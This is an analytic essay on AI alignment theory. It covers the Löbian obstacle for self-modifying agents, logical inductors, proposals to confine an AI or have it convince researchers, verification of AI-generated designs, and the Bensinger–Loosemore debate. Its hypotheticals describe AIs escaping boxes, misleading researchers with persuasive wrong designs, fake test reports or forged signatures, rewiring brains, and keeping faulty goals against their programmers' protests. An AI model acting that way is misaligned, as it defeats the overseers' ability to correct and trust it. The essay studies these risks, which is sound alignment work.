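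Fallenstein and Soares describe another approach with the same strengths. Fallenstein had proved that there is an infinite sequence of sound theories, each of which can prove the next one reliable about a limited class of statements. The class includes statements such as "for all *t*, the AI does not destroy the world up to time *t*", provided that a computer could check the claim for each particular *t*. An agent using these theories can justify rewrites indefinitely. To cover utility as well as safety, Fallenstein and Soares give later times less and less weight. Everything after a distant enough date then makes only a tiny difference, so the agent can compare two plans by looking at finite stretches of time. A designer who thinks that people in the far future matter as much as people today would not want those weights.

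All these proofs also make assumptions about the world. For instance, the agent must be able to prove that its action installs the intended successor and that the successor's default is at least as good as its own. Soares (2014) showed in *Tiling agents in causal graphs* that such proofs are possible in one kind of environment, a causal graph (a diagram of which things affect which) with a particular structure. Nobody has shown that they are possible in the actual world.

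### Probabilities instead of proofs

An agent might also avoid the obstacle by settling for high probability. A 2013 draft by Paul Christiano and colleagues describes a system that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. If the probability of φ is strictly between *a* and *b*, then the system is certain of that fact:

If *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P(*a* < P(φ) < *b*) = 1.

The system can determine its own probabilities to any finite precision but never exactly, and this avoids contradiction. Suppose a sentence amounts to "the system gives this sentence a probability below 50%". If its probability were 40%, the system could determine that this was below 50% and would have to assign the sentence a probability of 100%, which is a contradiction. A probability of 60% fails in a similar way. A probability of exactly 50% is consistent, because the system can't rule out that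 the figure is slightly lower or higher.

Replacing proof with probability looked like a way round Löb's theorem, since the system could have near-complete knowledge of its own beliefs. But according to Fallenstein and Soares, such a system faces almost the same procrastination paradox as systems that use proofs. Using probability doesn't help if the agent can still put off acting because it expects its successor to act.

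Logical inductors are a later and more developed approach, in which confidence in a theory grows with experience. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Roughly, the market is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits from it while having limited money to lose and computing trades reasonably quickly, which means the prices have no pattern of errors that such a trader could exploit forever.

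Logical inductors come to strongly trust their own reasoning. The longer paper, *Logical Induction* (2016), shows how they can trust a theory that doesn't prove its own consistency. If the theory is consistent, then for any rule that sets a daily limit on proof length, however fast the limit grows, there is a day after which the inductor is always nearly certain that no proof within the current limit leads to a contradiction. It can come to trust a stronger theory in the same way. For example, an inductor that starts from ordinary arithmetic can learn to trust ZFC, assuming that ZFC is consistent. An agent with such beliefs might not have to make its successors' mathematics weaker in each generation.

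This trust is selective, because inductors also learn to distrust inconsistent theories, even when the shortest proof of a contradiction is very long. But a tiling agent needs much more. The theorems put no limit on how long the learning takes, and an inductor never becomes certain that its theory is consistent for proofs of every length. A logical inductor also only forms beliefs. It has no goal and takes no actions, so its trust in its own reasoning doesn't show that a successor will use good reasoning to pursue the right goal.

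### Whether real AIs would meet the obstacle

No existing AI chooses its actions by searching for proofs in set theory. Fallenstein and Soares acknowledge their formal agents are unrealistic, but they expect a self-improving AI to use some kind of formal logic whenever it needs to be very confident about a property of a later version's code. They also think similar problems will probably arise without formal proofs, and the failure of Christiano's system is some evidence for that. A version of Löb's theorem also holds for reasoners with limited computing resources, as Critch (2016) proved in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*.

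An AI could judge from experience that its changes are safe enough, without proving it. Parents don't prove that their children will share their values, and engineers trust software after testing it. This is a reasonable objection to treating the Löbian obstacle as a barrier to building capable AI, but relying on experience is less reassuring over a long series of changes. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky wants techniques that would allow a billion self-modifications in a row without losing the guarantee. If each modification had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting the goal, the goal would have only about a 37% chance of surviving all of them. Real changes wouldn't be independent, and an AI might repair some errors, but it would be hard to show by testing alone that the risk per change was that low.

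People could instead take over the step that defeats the tiling agent. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, a 2026 paper on programs that inspect and modify themselves, argues that progress in software verification and in language models makes such programs worth revisiting. If each modification must come with a proof, it is possible to prove properties of the whole system even as it changes. In one such design, people would trust a fixed proof checker, so the AI would never have to prove that the checker was trustworthy. The difficulty would return if the AI could replace the checker. Friendliness would also be hard to state as a property to be proved.

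### Human welfare and paperclips

The mathematics does not depend on what *G* is. Fallenstein and Soares assume that someone has already written the goal as a definition of the agent's expected utility in the language of set theory, and that this definition includes the agent's model of the world. An agent that values paperclips faces the same obstacle as one that values human welfare, and it can use the same workarounds.

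Yudkowsky expects that unfriendly AIs will also find a way to guarantee that their successors keep their goals. In what he considers the default case, an AI whose makers had only shallow insights at first improves itself haphazardly, and its values may drift. Later it becomes intelligent enough for guaranteed self-improvement, "at which point its values freeze (forever)". Such an AI can pass on its goal perfectly without knowing or caring what would be good for people.

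This is a serious problem for the argument about successors. If keeping successors true to a goal included the problem of finding out what is good for people, a self-improving paperclip maker's description would include that problem too, and it plainly doesn't. Both AIs need a way to pass on a goal, but neither needs to know how to find the right goal to do that. MIRI's research agenda, Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, also separates the two problems. It lists Vingean reflection under highly reliable agent designs and gives the specification of values its own heading.

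Designers who give an AI the goal "solve friendly AI" still face the problem of passing goals on to successors. If that AI improves itself, its later versions must keep working on friendliness, and the friendly AI it designs must keep its values too. But this is perhaps the part of the work that designers can most easily leave to the AI, because almost any AI that cares about its goal has a reason to make sure its successors pursue it. An AI has no reason of its own, however, to correct a goal that its designers wrote badly. The designers would also still have to protect the goal early on, when the AI can already change itself but can't yet guarantee the results.

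Yudkowsky wants the guarantee to cover the standard the AI uses to search for actions, rather than the external consequences of those actions. Even a complete guarantee would therefore ensure only that each successor aims at the same goal, and a successor could still fail to achieve it.

### A friendly AI with unfinished values

The best defence of the 2015 replier's argument, suggested by his remark about learning from humans, is that a friendly AI wouldn't start with a finished goal. Yudkowsky doesn't want it to start with one either. He describes setting its values as "an extremely meta operation", in which the AI carries out something like coherent extrapolated volition and then outputs new code to overwrite itself. Until this process ends, the AI and every successor it builds must keep working out what their goal is, which a paperclip maker never has to do.

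The defence partly succeeds for AIs of this kind. But they have to search for what people value because their designers left their values unfinished, and they would have to do so even if they never built a successor. Such an AI passes on a procedure for finding values, and in the mathematics of tiling, a procedure can serve as the goal just as well as a list of values can. The agent in Fallenstein and Soares's model needs only a definition of its expected utility, and they don't assume that it can ever calculate the result.

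The economist Robin Hanson argued similarly in the comments on Yudkowsky's post that "even very meta loves are loves", comparing loving Suzy with loving whichever woman a panel of judges selects. He described Yudkowsky's project as an attempt to create an AI to take over the world, and warned that many people would see it as an act of war against them. Yudkowsky replied that leaving the choice to everyone's considered values was an attempt to be fair. Whether or not the indirect goal is fair, people must still write it before the AI can pass it on.

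Passing on a goal is harder in one respect for an AI that is still finding its values. A paperclip maker can reject any successor whose goal differs from its own, but this AI must allow some changes of goal, and eventually perhaps a complete replacement, while rejecting changes caused by a fault or by a successor's bad reasoning. It would need a proof, or at least strong evidence, that the new goal is what its procedure for finding values yields. If that procedure is vague about when the search has finished or what counts as a correct result, the AI has nothing definite to check the new goal against, however good its logic is.

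## Two substitute goals: staying confined and convincing the researchers

An AI can check its successors only against a goal that somebody has defined, so designers might begin with a goal that is easier to define than friendliness. LessWrong users suggested two such goals some years before the 2015 exchange. The first was for the AI to stay confined above all else, and the second was for researchers to become convinced that they knew how to build a friendly AI. Designers would not have to write down what is good for people, but they would have to define "confined" or "convinced".

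### An AI that keeps its own shackles

The confinement proposal comes from a forum discussion around the end of 2009. Someone had objected that a boxed AI, which can reach the outside world only through a narrow channel such as a text screen, could persuade its keepers to let it out and then destroy its shackles. The proposer replied that the AI wouldn't want to destroy them, because keeping them would be its top goal. The proposer thought this goal would be much easier to program than helping people lead happy and healthy lives.

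Another objection was that an AI with access to its own source code may change so much that nobody can predict its goals. The proposer answered that Yudkowsky already hoped to write a self-modifying AI that would keep the same goals, and that Yudkowsky could give it an easier goal as a step towards a truly friendly AI. This answer is good but limited. The mathematics of passing a goal on to a successor is the same for any goal, so a method that preserved friendliness should also preserve the goal of staying confined.

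A critic in the thread argued that the goal wouldn't be much easier to program, estimating "maybe 98% as much work" and definitely not 10%. They thought most of the difficulty lies in turning a wish in English into code that makes a machine carry it out, which designers must do for any wish. The critic compared the proposer to someone who expects an AI that understands Esperanto, an invented language with a very regular grammar, to be considerably easier to write than one that understands English. They added that the ancient Greeks wouldn't have found a .22 calibre semi-automatic pistol much easier to build than a .45, although the .22 is less powerful.

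The proposer rejected the comparison with Esperanto. If designers had to prove that an AI understood a language thoroughly, Esperanto would be easier, because English is irregular and has many words that sound alike. Similarly, designers who want to prove that an AI has a certain utility function must put all the information about that function into the code, so a simpler function should be easier to write and to prove correct.

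The proposer finally asked whether the critic thought friendly AI was hard because people have no general system for formalising things, rather than because human morality is hard to formalise. The critic replied "Pretty much", but preferred "rigorously communicating" to "formalising".

### How much of the work is shared

The disagreement comes down to a sum:

cost of a goal = shared cost + cost of that particular goal

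The shared effort is the work designers must do for any goal, such as finding a way to turn wishes into code. The table sets the total effort for friendliness at 100 and uses invented numbers for everything else.

| Shared cost | Friendliness's own cost | Confinement's own cost | Confinement's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 2 | 0.2 | 98.2 |
| 20 | 80 | 8 | 28 |
| 20 | 80 | 78 | 98 |

In the top two rows, the part specific to confinement is a tenth as hard as the part specific to friendliness. The critic is right if the difficulty of the shared part is 98, and the proposer is right if it is 20. The bottom row also gives the critic's figure, but because confinement there is nearly as hard to define as friendliness. Nobody in the exchange had measured any of these difficulties, and the 98% was a guess about technology that didn't exist.

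The split also determines how much a confined AI could help. Designers must finish the shared work before they have a confined AI, so they can hand over only what is left. With a split of 98 and 2, they could hand over at most 2 units of work. With a split of 20 and 80, they could hand over up to 80 units after doing 28 themselves.

Another commenter gave a reason to expect a large amount of shared work. If human values are too complex to write out by hand, people need a tool to do it automatically. Once built, the tool will work on all human values, so they gain nothing by asking for less. They also can't save effort by building only part of the tool, just as a random half of a computer's circuits won't make a working computer.

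This is a good argument that friendliness adds little difficulty once the tool exists. But confinement may not need the tool, since an AI might be able to stay on one computer without knowing much about what people value. The critic's comparison assumes that confinement is like a smaller pistol, which Greek engineers couldn't have built either, but it may be more like a bow, which they could build.

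A goal that is simple to write may also be hard to install. In a separate forum discussion, a commenter argued that maximising paperclips seems like an easy goal only to people who imagine programming it explicitly. Getting a general learning machine to value paperclips would be much harder, the commenter said, because the designers could only shape its goal indirectly, through what it learns. The commenter conceded that extremely simple utility functions are easier to implement, but said they tend to be dangerous. Language models have since made English instructions much easier to use, but designers must still install the goal.

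Some formal work suggests that the difficulty of alignment depends heavily on the goal. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* describes a lower bound on the work needed to align agents that have limited computing power and learn about the world by sampling it. The bound can grow exponentially when alignment has to cover rare events. A goal with few important exceptions could therefore be far easier to instil than friendliness, which favours the proposer. But confinement may not be such a goal, because an escape is itself a rare event and the AI would have to recognise every kind of escape.

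### What counts as confined

An AI whose goal is to affect nothing outside its box would fail as soon as it started running, because its computer uses energy, gives off heat, and exerts a slight gravitational pull on everything around it. Refusing to compute wouldn't help, because that choice also affects the outside world. Commenters in the 2009 thread made these points, and one called "affect" a magical category.

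The phrase comes from *Magical Categories*, an essay about machines that learn concepts from examples. A program can easily tell a photo of a camouflaged tank from a photo of an empty forest, because the pixels differ. But the pixels don't determine whether either photo is a positive example, which depends on the concept being learned. Similarly, physics doesn't determine that a computer's heat is harmless and an email to a stranger is an escape. People draw that line because they care about what the email might lead to, so a full definition of confinement has to include some of the values that the designers hoped to leave out.

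The designers could choose a narrower goal, such as keeping a particular set of locks intact. This is easier to write, but the AI could meet it while running a copy of itself elsewhere, as it could with a promise to sleep. It might also collect weapons to guard the locks or stop people from ever changing them, because an AI that values the locks doesn't necessarily value its keepers' control over them.

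Even a perfect definition of confinement might leave the AI useless. In a later forum discussion, somebody suggested giving an AI a goal of "boxedness" and letting it work on friendliness inside a cube one kilometre across. Another user agreed that this was probably somewhat easier than friendliness, though the designers would still have to prove that the goal would survive self-improvement. Someone then pointed out that a good boxed AI would do nothing that people could use to make an unboxed one. This might rule out solving any problem, and would certainly seem to rule out designing a friendly AI, which people intend to run without a box. The same person warned that a boxed AI might not care whether it simulated conscious people, so it could do serious harm without leaving the box.

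The designers could let the confined AI release a design for a friendly AI but nothing else. The AI would then need a test for whether a design is friendly, and confinement was supposed to let the designers postpone devising one. It would also need a reason to do the research, since wanting to stay confined doesn't give it one. Alternatively, it could show people whatever it found and let them judge.

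### Convincing the researchers

The other substitute goal is to convince the researchers that they have solved friendly AI. It appears in a comment on *Recommended Reading for Friendly AI Research*, a study list that Vladimir Nesov posted on LessWrong in 2010. The commenter observed that people have no oracle to tell them whether they have solved the problem, so they work until they are convinced that they have the answer and then implement it. The commenter called this state of mind C, for "convinced", and suggested that designers could define C formally and build an AI that provably pursues only the creation of C. The definition would give them a measurable criterion for success, which the commenter thought would be valuable even without an AI.

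The premise is mostly right, since even a machine-checked proof helps people only if they are convinced that the checker works and that the theorem means what they think it means. But conviction is useful because it usually comes from good evidence, just as a thermometer is useful because warm air usually raises its reading. A machine whose only goal is a high reading can hold a match under the bulb, and a machine whose only goal is to convince researchers can mislead them.

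An AI that wants C could find a correct design and explain it well. It could also find a wrong design and write a more persuasive explanation, tailored to what these researchers tend to overlook. Or it could report successful tests that never took place. If the definition of C describes a pattern of brain activity, drugs or surgery might produce that pattern without any design. The AI might then keep the researchers away from anyone who could change their minds.

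Some invented numbers show what happens to the value of their judgement. Suppose one candidate design in ten is right, and careful researchers find 80% of right designs convincing but only 5% of wrong ones. When a design convinces them, the probability that it is right is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 64%.

Now suppose an AI can make wrong designs convincing 80% of the time, as often as right ones. The probability that a convincing design is right falls to 10%, the same as before anyone looked at it, though the researchers may feel no less sure.

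Earlier in the same thread, a commenter had raised a similar idea and met an objection. The commenter imagined a function that predicts how people would feel in any situation. If designers also asked how people would feel on hearing a situation described alongside all the alternatives, they might be able to recover people's preferences. The reply was that the function's output would be highest for a "wireheading stimulus", something that produces the feeling directly, as an electrode in the brain might. The commenter wasn't sure that any verbal description could affect them so strongly. That is a reasonable doubt about a single description, but an AI that wants C could talk to the researchers for years.

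It might also look reliable for much of that time. Another forum comment describes an AI like this, which people train with a reward button. The button works well while the AI can't outwit them. Later, the AI has a reason to claim that the rewards have made it moral, and eventually it turns all available matter into reward-button circuitry. An AI that wants C might begin with honest research because it has no other way to convince anyone, then switch when it finds an easier way.

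Designers could add conditions to C, such as requiring that the researchers be convinced by good arguments, without deception or interference with their minds. But every argument changes a mind to some extent, and a good argument is roughly one that tends to convince people of true things more than false ones. To write these conditions precisely, designers would have to say when conviction is good evidence that a design is friendly, and if they could do that, they would already have much of what they need for a test of friendliness. Simpler versions of the goal omit these conditions. The AI could satisfy "five named researchers sign a statement", for example, by forging the signatures.

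### An artificial researcher

Before suggesting C, the same commenter had described a less formal plan, in which designers would build something like an advanced altruistic human without many of the motives that evolution gave people. As it learned more about human reasoning and motivation, it could propose its own solutions to friendly AI. The commenter recognised that these solutions might be convincing but manipulative, but thought the AI would only have to be more trustworthy than a human researcher, for example because an analysis of its reasoning algorithm showed that it had no Machiavellian ability. The commenter asked whether someone could build "a robot Vladimir" that would solve the problem faster than the human Vladimir, and why that should be less safe.

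This plan is better than C because the AI is supposed to care about more than the researchers' state of mind. The comparison with humans is also fair, since people already rely on researchers whose motives they can't inspect. But a human level of trustworthiness may be enough only when someone has limited power and colleagues who can check their work. An AI that understood human reasoning well enough to explain friendliness would probably also know how to mislead people. Its designers would have to show that it didn't want to, and that would depend on its goal.

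The replies appear to be Nesov's. He had earlier imagined an oracle for mathematical proofs and a million uploads (human minds running on computers) in a virtual world where experimenters could repeat any experiment. Even then, he thought, people wouldn't know how to begin creating a friendly AI, because they wouldn't know how to use the human data. Before starting an algorithm with humans as its parts, designers would need to solve several problems: it could still fail in various ways, they could come to regret how they had built it, and it would have to answer questions that no human can understand. To the suggestion of a robot Vladimir, he answered that speed wasn't the only issue, because the system would have to keep its original goal through quadrillions of self-modifications that nobody fully understood.

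His objection is strong against C, because that AI would act on its definition immediately. An artificial researcher that only writes reports could leave some of these problems for people to deal with after reading the reports.

A more recent proposal for a "scientist" AI is meant to remove the incentive to persuade anyone. One part of the system generates ideas and a neutral estimator checks them, while training excludes feedback about the effects of the system's outputs. If this works, the AI never learns that a convincing answer brings better results than a true one. But people would have to define "friendly" before they could usefully ask it whether a design is friendly.

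### Checking a design nobody could have found

Perhaps people don't need to trust the AI if they can check its work. In the discussion of boxedness, one user wrote that an AI people can trust to tell them how to build a friendly AI is already friendly. Another replied that "you just have to verify it". The AI would offer ideas, and people would work out whether those ideas were enough to make an AI friendly.

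The first user's claim is too strong, because people can use answers from a source they don't trust. If a program reports that 8,051 is 83 times 97, people can check it with one multiplication, whatever the program's goal is. The second user gave factoring as an example of a task for which an AI doesn't need to care about escaping.

The first user had a better argument about the people checking the AI's designs. An AI that can design a friendly AI must understand people well, so it can predict what they will do with any design it shows them and choose the one that leads them to do what serves its goal. The second user suggested an AI whose goal is to maximise the value of its output, so that it has no reason to hide anything in it. The first asked who would measure the value. If the AI uses its own measure, the designers have another utility function to get right. If it uses its creators'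 opinion, it has a reason to change them so that they value whatever it can easily produce, such as iron atoms.

The second user objected that all this assumes an AI can control people just by talking to them. An AI working on factoring probably can't, because it doesn't need to know anything about people. An AI working on friendliness, however, has to understand them in detail.

Experts can sometimes check a method they failed to find themselves. Mathematicians recently proved two 1966 conjectures about divisibility using a method suggested by the output of GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI language model. Experts seem to have overlooked the method since Paul Erdős's 1935 paper on the subject, but they could tell that it worked. However, they had exact statements to prove, and there is no such statement of what friendliness is.

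Designers might avoid this problem by dividing the research into smaller pieces. In another LessWrong debate, one participant suggested asking an AI for a machine-checkable proof of a lemma, a small result that helps to prove a larger one. A researcher could also ask it to predict how useful they would find each of ten papers, then read one at random and compare their rating with the prediction. The AI can't tell which paper the researcher will read, so it has a reason to judge all ten carefully. If other people wrote the papers, it also has little opportunity to make a bad one look good.

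The same participant argued that if 10 to 50 people could solve AI safety in less than 50 years, then 100 to 500 AIs, not much more capable than people but running 1,200 times as fast, should be able to do it in less than a month. The arithmetic is right, since 50 years divided by 1,200 is about 15 days. But as an opponent in the debate objected, people would have very little time to check the results. In one day, 300 such AIs would do as much work as one researcher does in nearly 1,000 years.

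The opponent also expected these AIs to be better at technical problems than at predicting people's philosophical judgements, so they might do more to make AI powerful than to make it friendly. The first participant replied that technical skill could also produce software for detecting unintended behaviour, and that the AIs could check one another while people monitored a random sample.

Random checks work well against mistakes that recur. If people check a random tenth of the work, they have a better than 99% chance of reading a mistake that occurs independently in 50 places, but only a 10% chance of reading one that occurs once. They must also recognise the mistake when they read it. One multiplication checks an entire factorisation, but a design for a friendly AI might depend on thousands of steps, and one wrong step in its definition of what is good for people could be enough to ruin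 it.

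## An instruction to become friendly later

If people can't reliably check a definition of what is good for them, they might leave the definition to an AI that has become smarter than they are. They would instruct the seed AI to adopt friendliness once it is smart enough to understand it. In a 2013 LessWrong essay, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*, Rob Bensinger argued that programmers can't write this instruction into the seed AI without first solving much of the problem they hoped to postpone.

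### Too confused to be dangerous

Bensinger was answering Richard Loosemore, the AI researcher who found the story of the dopamine bottles absurd. Loosemore had written that a machine unable to tell "maximize human pleasure" from putting everyone on a dopamine drip would be just as confused about everything else. It wouldn't know that a million amps would destroy its own circuits, or which end of a weapon to point at its enemy, so it would never become powerful enough to threaten anyone.

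Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, turned this into a charge of inconsistency. One of his targets was Yudkowsky's thought experiment about an AI that is trained to recognise smiling faces and ends up covering the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Loosemore sided with the researcher Bill Hibbard, who had objected that this AI would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a tiny smiley face from a human smile.

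If they are right, telling an AI to "become friendly later" is close to a complete solution, because an AI that misunderstands the instruction is too weak to do harm, and one that understands it will carry it out. Bensinger's title refers to a case this argument omits, in which the AI knows exactly what its makers meant but has no goal that gives it a reason to care.

### Following what people mean

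Bensinger compares three ways to make an AI satisfy human preferences. Programmers could write particular preferences into the AI, which is direct specification. They could program it to discover people's preferences and satisfy them. Or they could program it to follow the real meaning of instructions, then tell it in English to satisfy people's preferences. "Become friendly later" relies on the third method, because the mature AI has to interpret "friendly" as its makers meant it.

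He raises seven objections to relying on this method, several of which concern the difficulty of language. For example, meaning might turn out to be ten thousand different problems, or more of a muddle than ethics. These objections look weaker now that language models have learned to interpret English without anyone writing down a theory of meaning.

Another objection is that an AI may need to know most of human values before it can fully understand "be friendly". If designers had to program that understanding by hand, they would have to do the work of building a friendly AI and also add the instruction to become friendly later. If the AI could learn human values itself, adding the instruction might take very little extra work.

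Bensinger's point about obedience has held up better. Someone who asks a builder for the cheapest roof also wants it to keep the rain out, but wouldn't think to say so. A builder who follows only the literal request could put up a roof that leaks. An AI could avoid this by acting on everything the speaker takes for granted as well as on what they say. But then it would be working out the speaker's preferences and satisfying them, so its designers would need much of what the method of discovering preferences requires.

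In the forum discussion, one commenter described an AI that takes orders in English as maximising its current interpretation of some text. It would try to improve its grasp of English, but the commenter feared that it would choose whatever "improvement" made its goal easiest to reach. If told to make everyone happy, it might reinterpret the sentence as "set your own score to the highest possible number". Someone replied that the AI would evaluate a proposed change by the meaning it accepts now, under which the change would achieve nothing.

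The reply may well be right, but it raises a problem for the instruction to "become friendly later". An AI that judges every change by its current interpretation of "friendly" will keep the crude interpretation it started with, unless its makers specify what makes one interpretation better than another.

Some participants preferred English anyway, because they expected it to fail less badly. One argued that a single mistake can make a formal specification fail catastrophically, just as some logic programs can prove any falsehood once they contain one false belief. The same commenter expected the worst result of using English to resemble *With Folded Hands*, a Jack Williamson story in which robots protect people so thoroughly that people have almost nothing left to do. Bensinger answered that the AI would still have to translate the English into some internal goal, which adds another step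 that can go wrong. Neither had evidence about how such systems fail in practice.

### The order of events

The objection that Bensinger develops at most length is about timing. People can't ask a superintelligence what code they should have built it from.

Programmers write the seed's goal while the seed understands very little. At that stage, the word "friendliness" in their code is only a label, and the seed can't work out what they meant by it. Loosemore quotes Yudkowsky's name for the opposite assumption, that a well-meaning "ghost in the machine" will read its own code and correct the programmers' mistakes. Without one, the programmers have to replace the word with something the seed can apply, such as a set of indicators they believe go with friendliness. The system may later become intelligent enough to understand what they meant, but the indicators will still determine what it does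 with that knowledge.

The programmers must also code a threshold for "smart enough" and a goal for the seed to pursue until it gets there. Suppose they have it run a factory and add the instruction to become friendly as a final clause. If its goal is to maximize the factory's output, it can foresee that a friendly version of itself might close the factory, so it has a reason to delete the clause or stay below the threshold. The programmers could avoid this by making the conversion the AI's goal from the start, but then the indicators matter immediately.

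All this assumes that people fix the goal before the AI understands them. *Varieties of Doom*, a later forum discussion, distinguishes what an AI understands as an "embryo", early in training, from what it understands as a superintelligence. If the embryo already knows what people mean by "friendly", and people can still change its goals, they might connect its goal to that knowledge instead of relying on indicators. Language models learn to interpret instructions long before they are superintelligent, so Bensinger's order of events is no longer a safe assumption. Designers would still have to make that connection, though, and an understanding good enough for conversation may not be good enough for a superintelligence to act on.

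### One faulty indicator

An invented case shows how the indicators could go wrong. The programmers tell the seed to wait until it can predict people's choices better than any psychologist, and then to adopt whichever goal would lead to the best scores on three indicators:

1. how long people live;
2. how rarely anyone forces or deceives anyone else;
3. what share of people's wishes come true.

Suppose the first two indicators capture exactly what the programmers want. The third is slightly wrong, because the share of wishes that come true can rise either when more wishes come true or when people have fewer wishes.

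The mistake makes no difference at first. A seed with modest abilities can raise the share only by curing diseases, building houses and so on, so programmers who test it at this stage will see it do what they hoped.

The grown system can compare far more goals. Under the goal the programmers had in mind, people live to 120, nobody forces or deceives them, and 70% of their wishes come true. The share stays at 70% because some wishes conflict, as when two runners want to win the same race, and because people who get what they want tend to form more ambitious wishes. Under a rival goal, people also live to 120 without force or deception, but the AI arranges for each generation to grow up wanting little beyond food, warmth and company. After a few generations, 99% of their wishes come true, so the system adopts the rival goal.

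The AI may fully understand that the programmers meant wishes people would form for themselves. When the programmers protest, it counts their wish to stop the plan as one more wish that won't come true. For as long as they live, this very slightly lowers the share of wishes that come true.

Someone might have noticed this fault and corrected it, but the programmers would have to find every such fault before the seed passed the threshold. The grown system would be much better than they were at finding goals that exploit any they missed.

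Bensinger writes that if one of the landmarks is a bit off, "we lose the world". The example shows how that could happen, but many errors would be harmless. If the programmers miscounted the days in a year, every lifespan would be off by the same proportion, and the ranking of goals might not change. A small error is dangerous when it gives some available goal a high score.

Bensinger also thinks a half-good being that edits its own morality is at least as likely to end up 40% good as 60% good. That may be true of an AI that edits itself clumsily. But a competent AI has a reason to preserve all its goals, good and bad, so it might well stay half good.

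There is also a case for avoiding designs that depend so heavily on the goal. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* accepts that even minor flaws in motivation could be a problem for some systems, but proposes building AIs that follow instructions in safe ways, which it says allows much more error. Such an AI most needs to reject opportunities to go rogue. In the invented case, an AI with the faulty indicator could do far less damage if it refused to change how people bring up their children without the parents' agreement. Its makers would still have to install that refusal, and they would have to give up the plan to let the AI adopt a permanent goal and act on it unsupervised.

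### Success at one and success at the other

Bensinger concludes that if programmers found code that made an AI care perfectly about their true intentions, and reliably change itself to fit those intentions better, they would have solved friendliness. Any trick that made further research unnecessary would itself be the solution.

This is close to true by definition, but the trick could still be easier to find than people had thought friendliness was. Suppose writing out human values has a difficulty of 100, and writing code that points to the makers' intentions has a difficulty of 15. Anyone who writes the pointer has solved friendliness, and a problem is only as hard as its easiest solution, so solving friendliness has a difficulty of at most 15. If there is no easier solution, writing the pointer is as hard as solving friendliness, but it takes 85% less work than writing out the values.

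Bensinger does give reasons to think that the pointer is hard to write, above all the argument about timing, but the equivalence isn't one of them. He also makes a more modest claim in his own summary, that people can't hand the entire problem to the AI. This leaves open how much of it they can hand over.

The equivalence holds only if the makers mean well. An AI that cared perfectly about the intentions of a dictator, or of the slave-owning Greeks, wouldn't be friendly. One could take "true intentions" to mean what the makers would want after correcting their moral mistakes, but then the pointer is harder to write because it has to specify what counts as a correction.

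### Loosemore's defence

Loosemore thought that Bensinger had missed his point, and he argues it at greater length in his 2014 papers. He suggests that the AI could include "checking code", which compares the actions its goal code selects with what the programmers said they intended. Yudkowsky had called a similar idea extremely good, but warned that an AI built to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains. Loosemore asks why an AI that has to check with the programmers before acting would rewire their brains without asking first. In a longer version of the paper, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he accuses Yudkowsky of assuming that the AI puts efficiency above everything else, and says that designers could simply give efficiency a low priority.

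He is right that the two designs differ, because rewiring the programmers serves the goal "maximise their satisfaction" but breaks the rule "ask before you act". But designers would still have to write the rule into the seed, including what counts as acting and asking. An AI could get the programmers to approve a bad plan by describing it misleadingly. A commenter also pointed out that deciding which discrepancies matter takes human judgement. Every new plan differs somehow from what the programmers described, so an AI without that judgement will either stop whenever it tries something new or let some bad plans through.

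Loosemore's central argument is that the AI in these stories would have to contradict itself. A superintelligence would know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities may be wrong, and that it often has to cut short its search for a plan. It should therefore take its programmers seriously if they told it that the dopamine plan came from a design error. He thinks the stories work only if the AI follows a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", meaning it never doubts its own conclusions. In the version IEET published, he adds that a machine willing to ignore such a glaring error would presumably have ignored others throughout its development, and so could hardly have become superintelligent.

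*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a forum discussion of his argument, includes the reply that the AI doesn't need this doctrine. It can doubt any of its factual beliefs without treating its goal as a belief that might be false. Suppose its goal is to make people's brain chemistry resemble a state extracted from training data. If the programmers protest, it learns only that they wanted something else, which it may have known already.

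This also answers the point about development. An AI that is wrong about physics has a reason to correct itself because its predictions fail, but an AI whose goal differs from what its makers intended can succeed at everything it tries. Bensinger observes that it is easy to reward a machine for being smarter but hard to reward it for giving increasingly correct answers to moral dilemmas.

Loosemore predicts that an AI with this contradiction in its design would notice it and redesign itself. In the abstract of his 2014 symposium paper, he says the AI would make itself "safe", but in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, the LessWrong version, he claims only that it would become less unstable and "(probably) safer". Even that may be too hopeful, because the AI could have a reason to repair its faulty reasoning without having a reason to change its goal.

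### Goals that nobody wrote by hand

Loosemore's objection to the kind of AI in these stories is stronger. He calls this design "Canonical Logical AI". Its symbols have clear meanings and stand for things in the world, and a separate component holds the AI's goals and calculates expected utility. In 2014 he noted that nobody had come close to building a generally intelligent system this way.

His alternative is "swarm relaxation", in which many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy a large number of weak constraints as well as they can. The AI's motives would work the same way, so they would take much more context into account and depend much less on any single line of code. He counts the world's roughly seven billion people as swarm relaxation intelligences, but concedes in the longer paper that nobody had built an artificial one. People also aren't an entirely reassuring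 example, since Bensinger thinks most of them would be unintentionally unfriendly if they had unlimited power.

Commenters on LessWrong made the objection more precise by asking why an AI should have a detailed understanding of happiness in its general knowledge and a separate, cruder one in its goal. If the goal used the same concept as the rest of the AI's thinking, the goal could improve as the AI learned, and designers might not need to instruct the AI to change goals later. On this view, an AI that knows what people mean but pursues a crude substitute results from separating its goal from its knowledge, which designers could choose not to do. Bensinger's essay doesn't rule this out, since it is mostly about a utility function that programmers give the seed AI at the start.

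The timing argument still applies to an AI with learned goals, but in a weaker form. The AI's motives depend on people's earlier choices, such as which examples to use and which behaviour to reward. Yudkowsky's smiley-face AI already relies on a trained classifier rather than a hand-written rule. He doubts that even a million labelled pictures would teach it to exclude every microscopic smiley face it might later be able to build.

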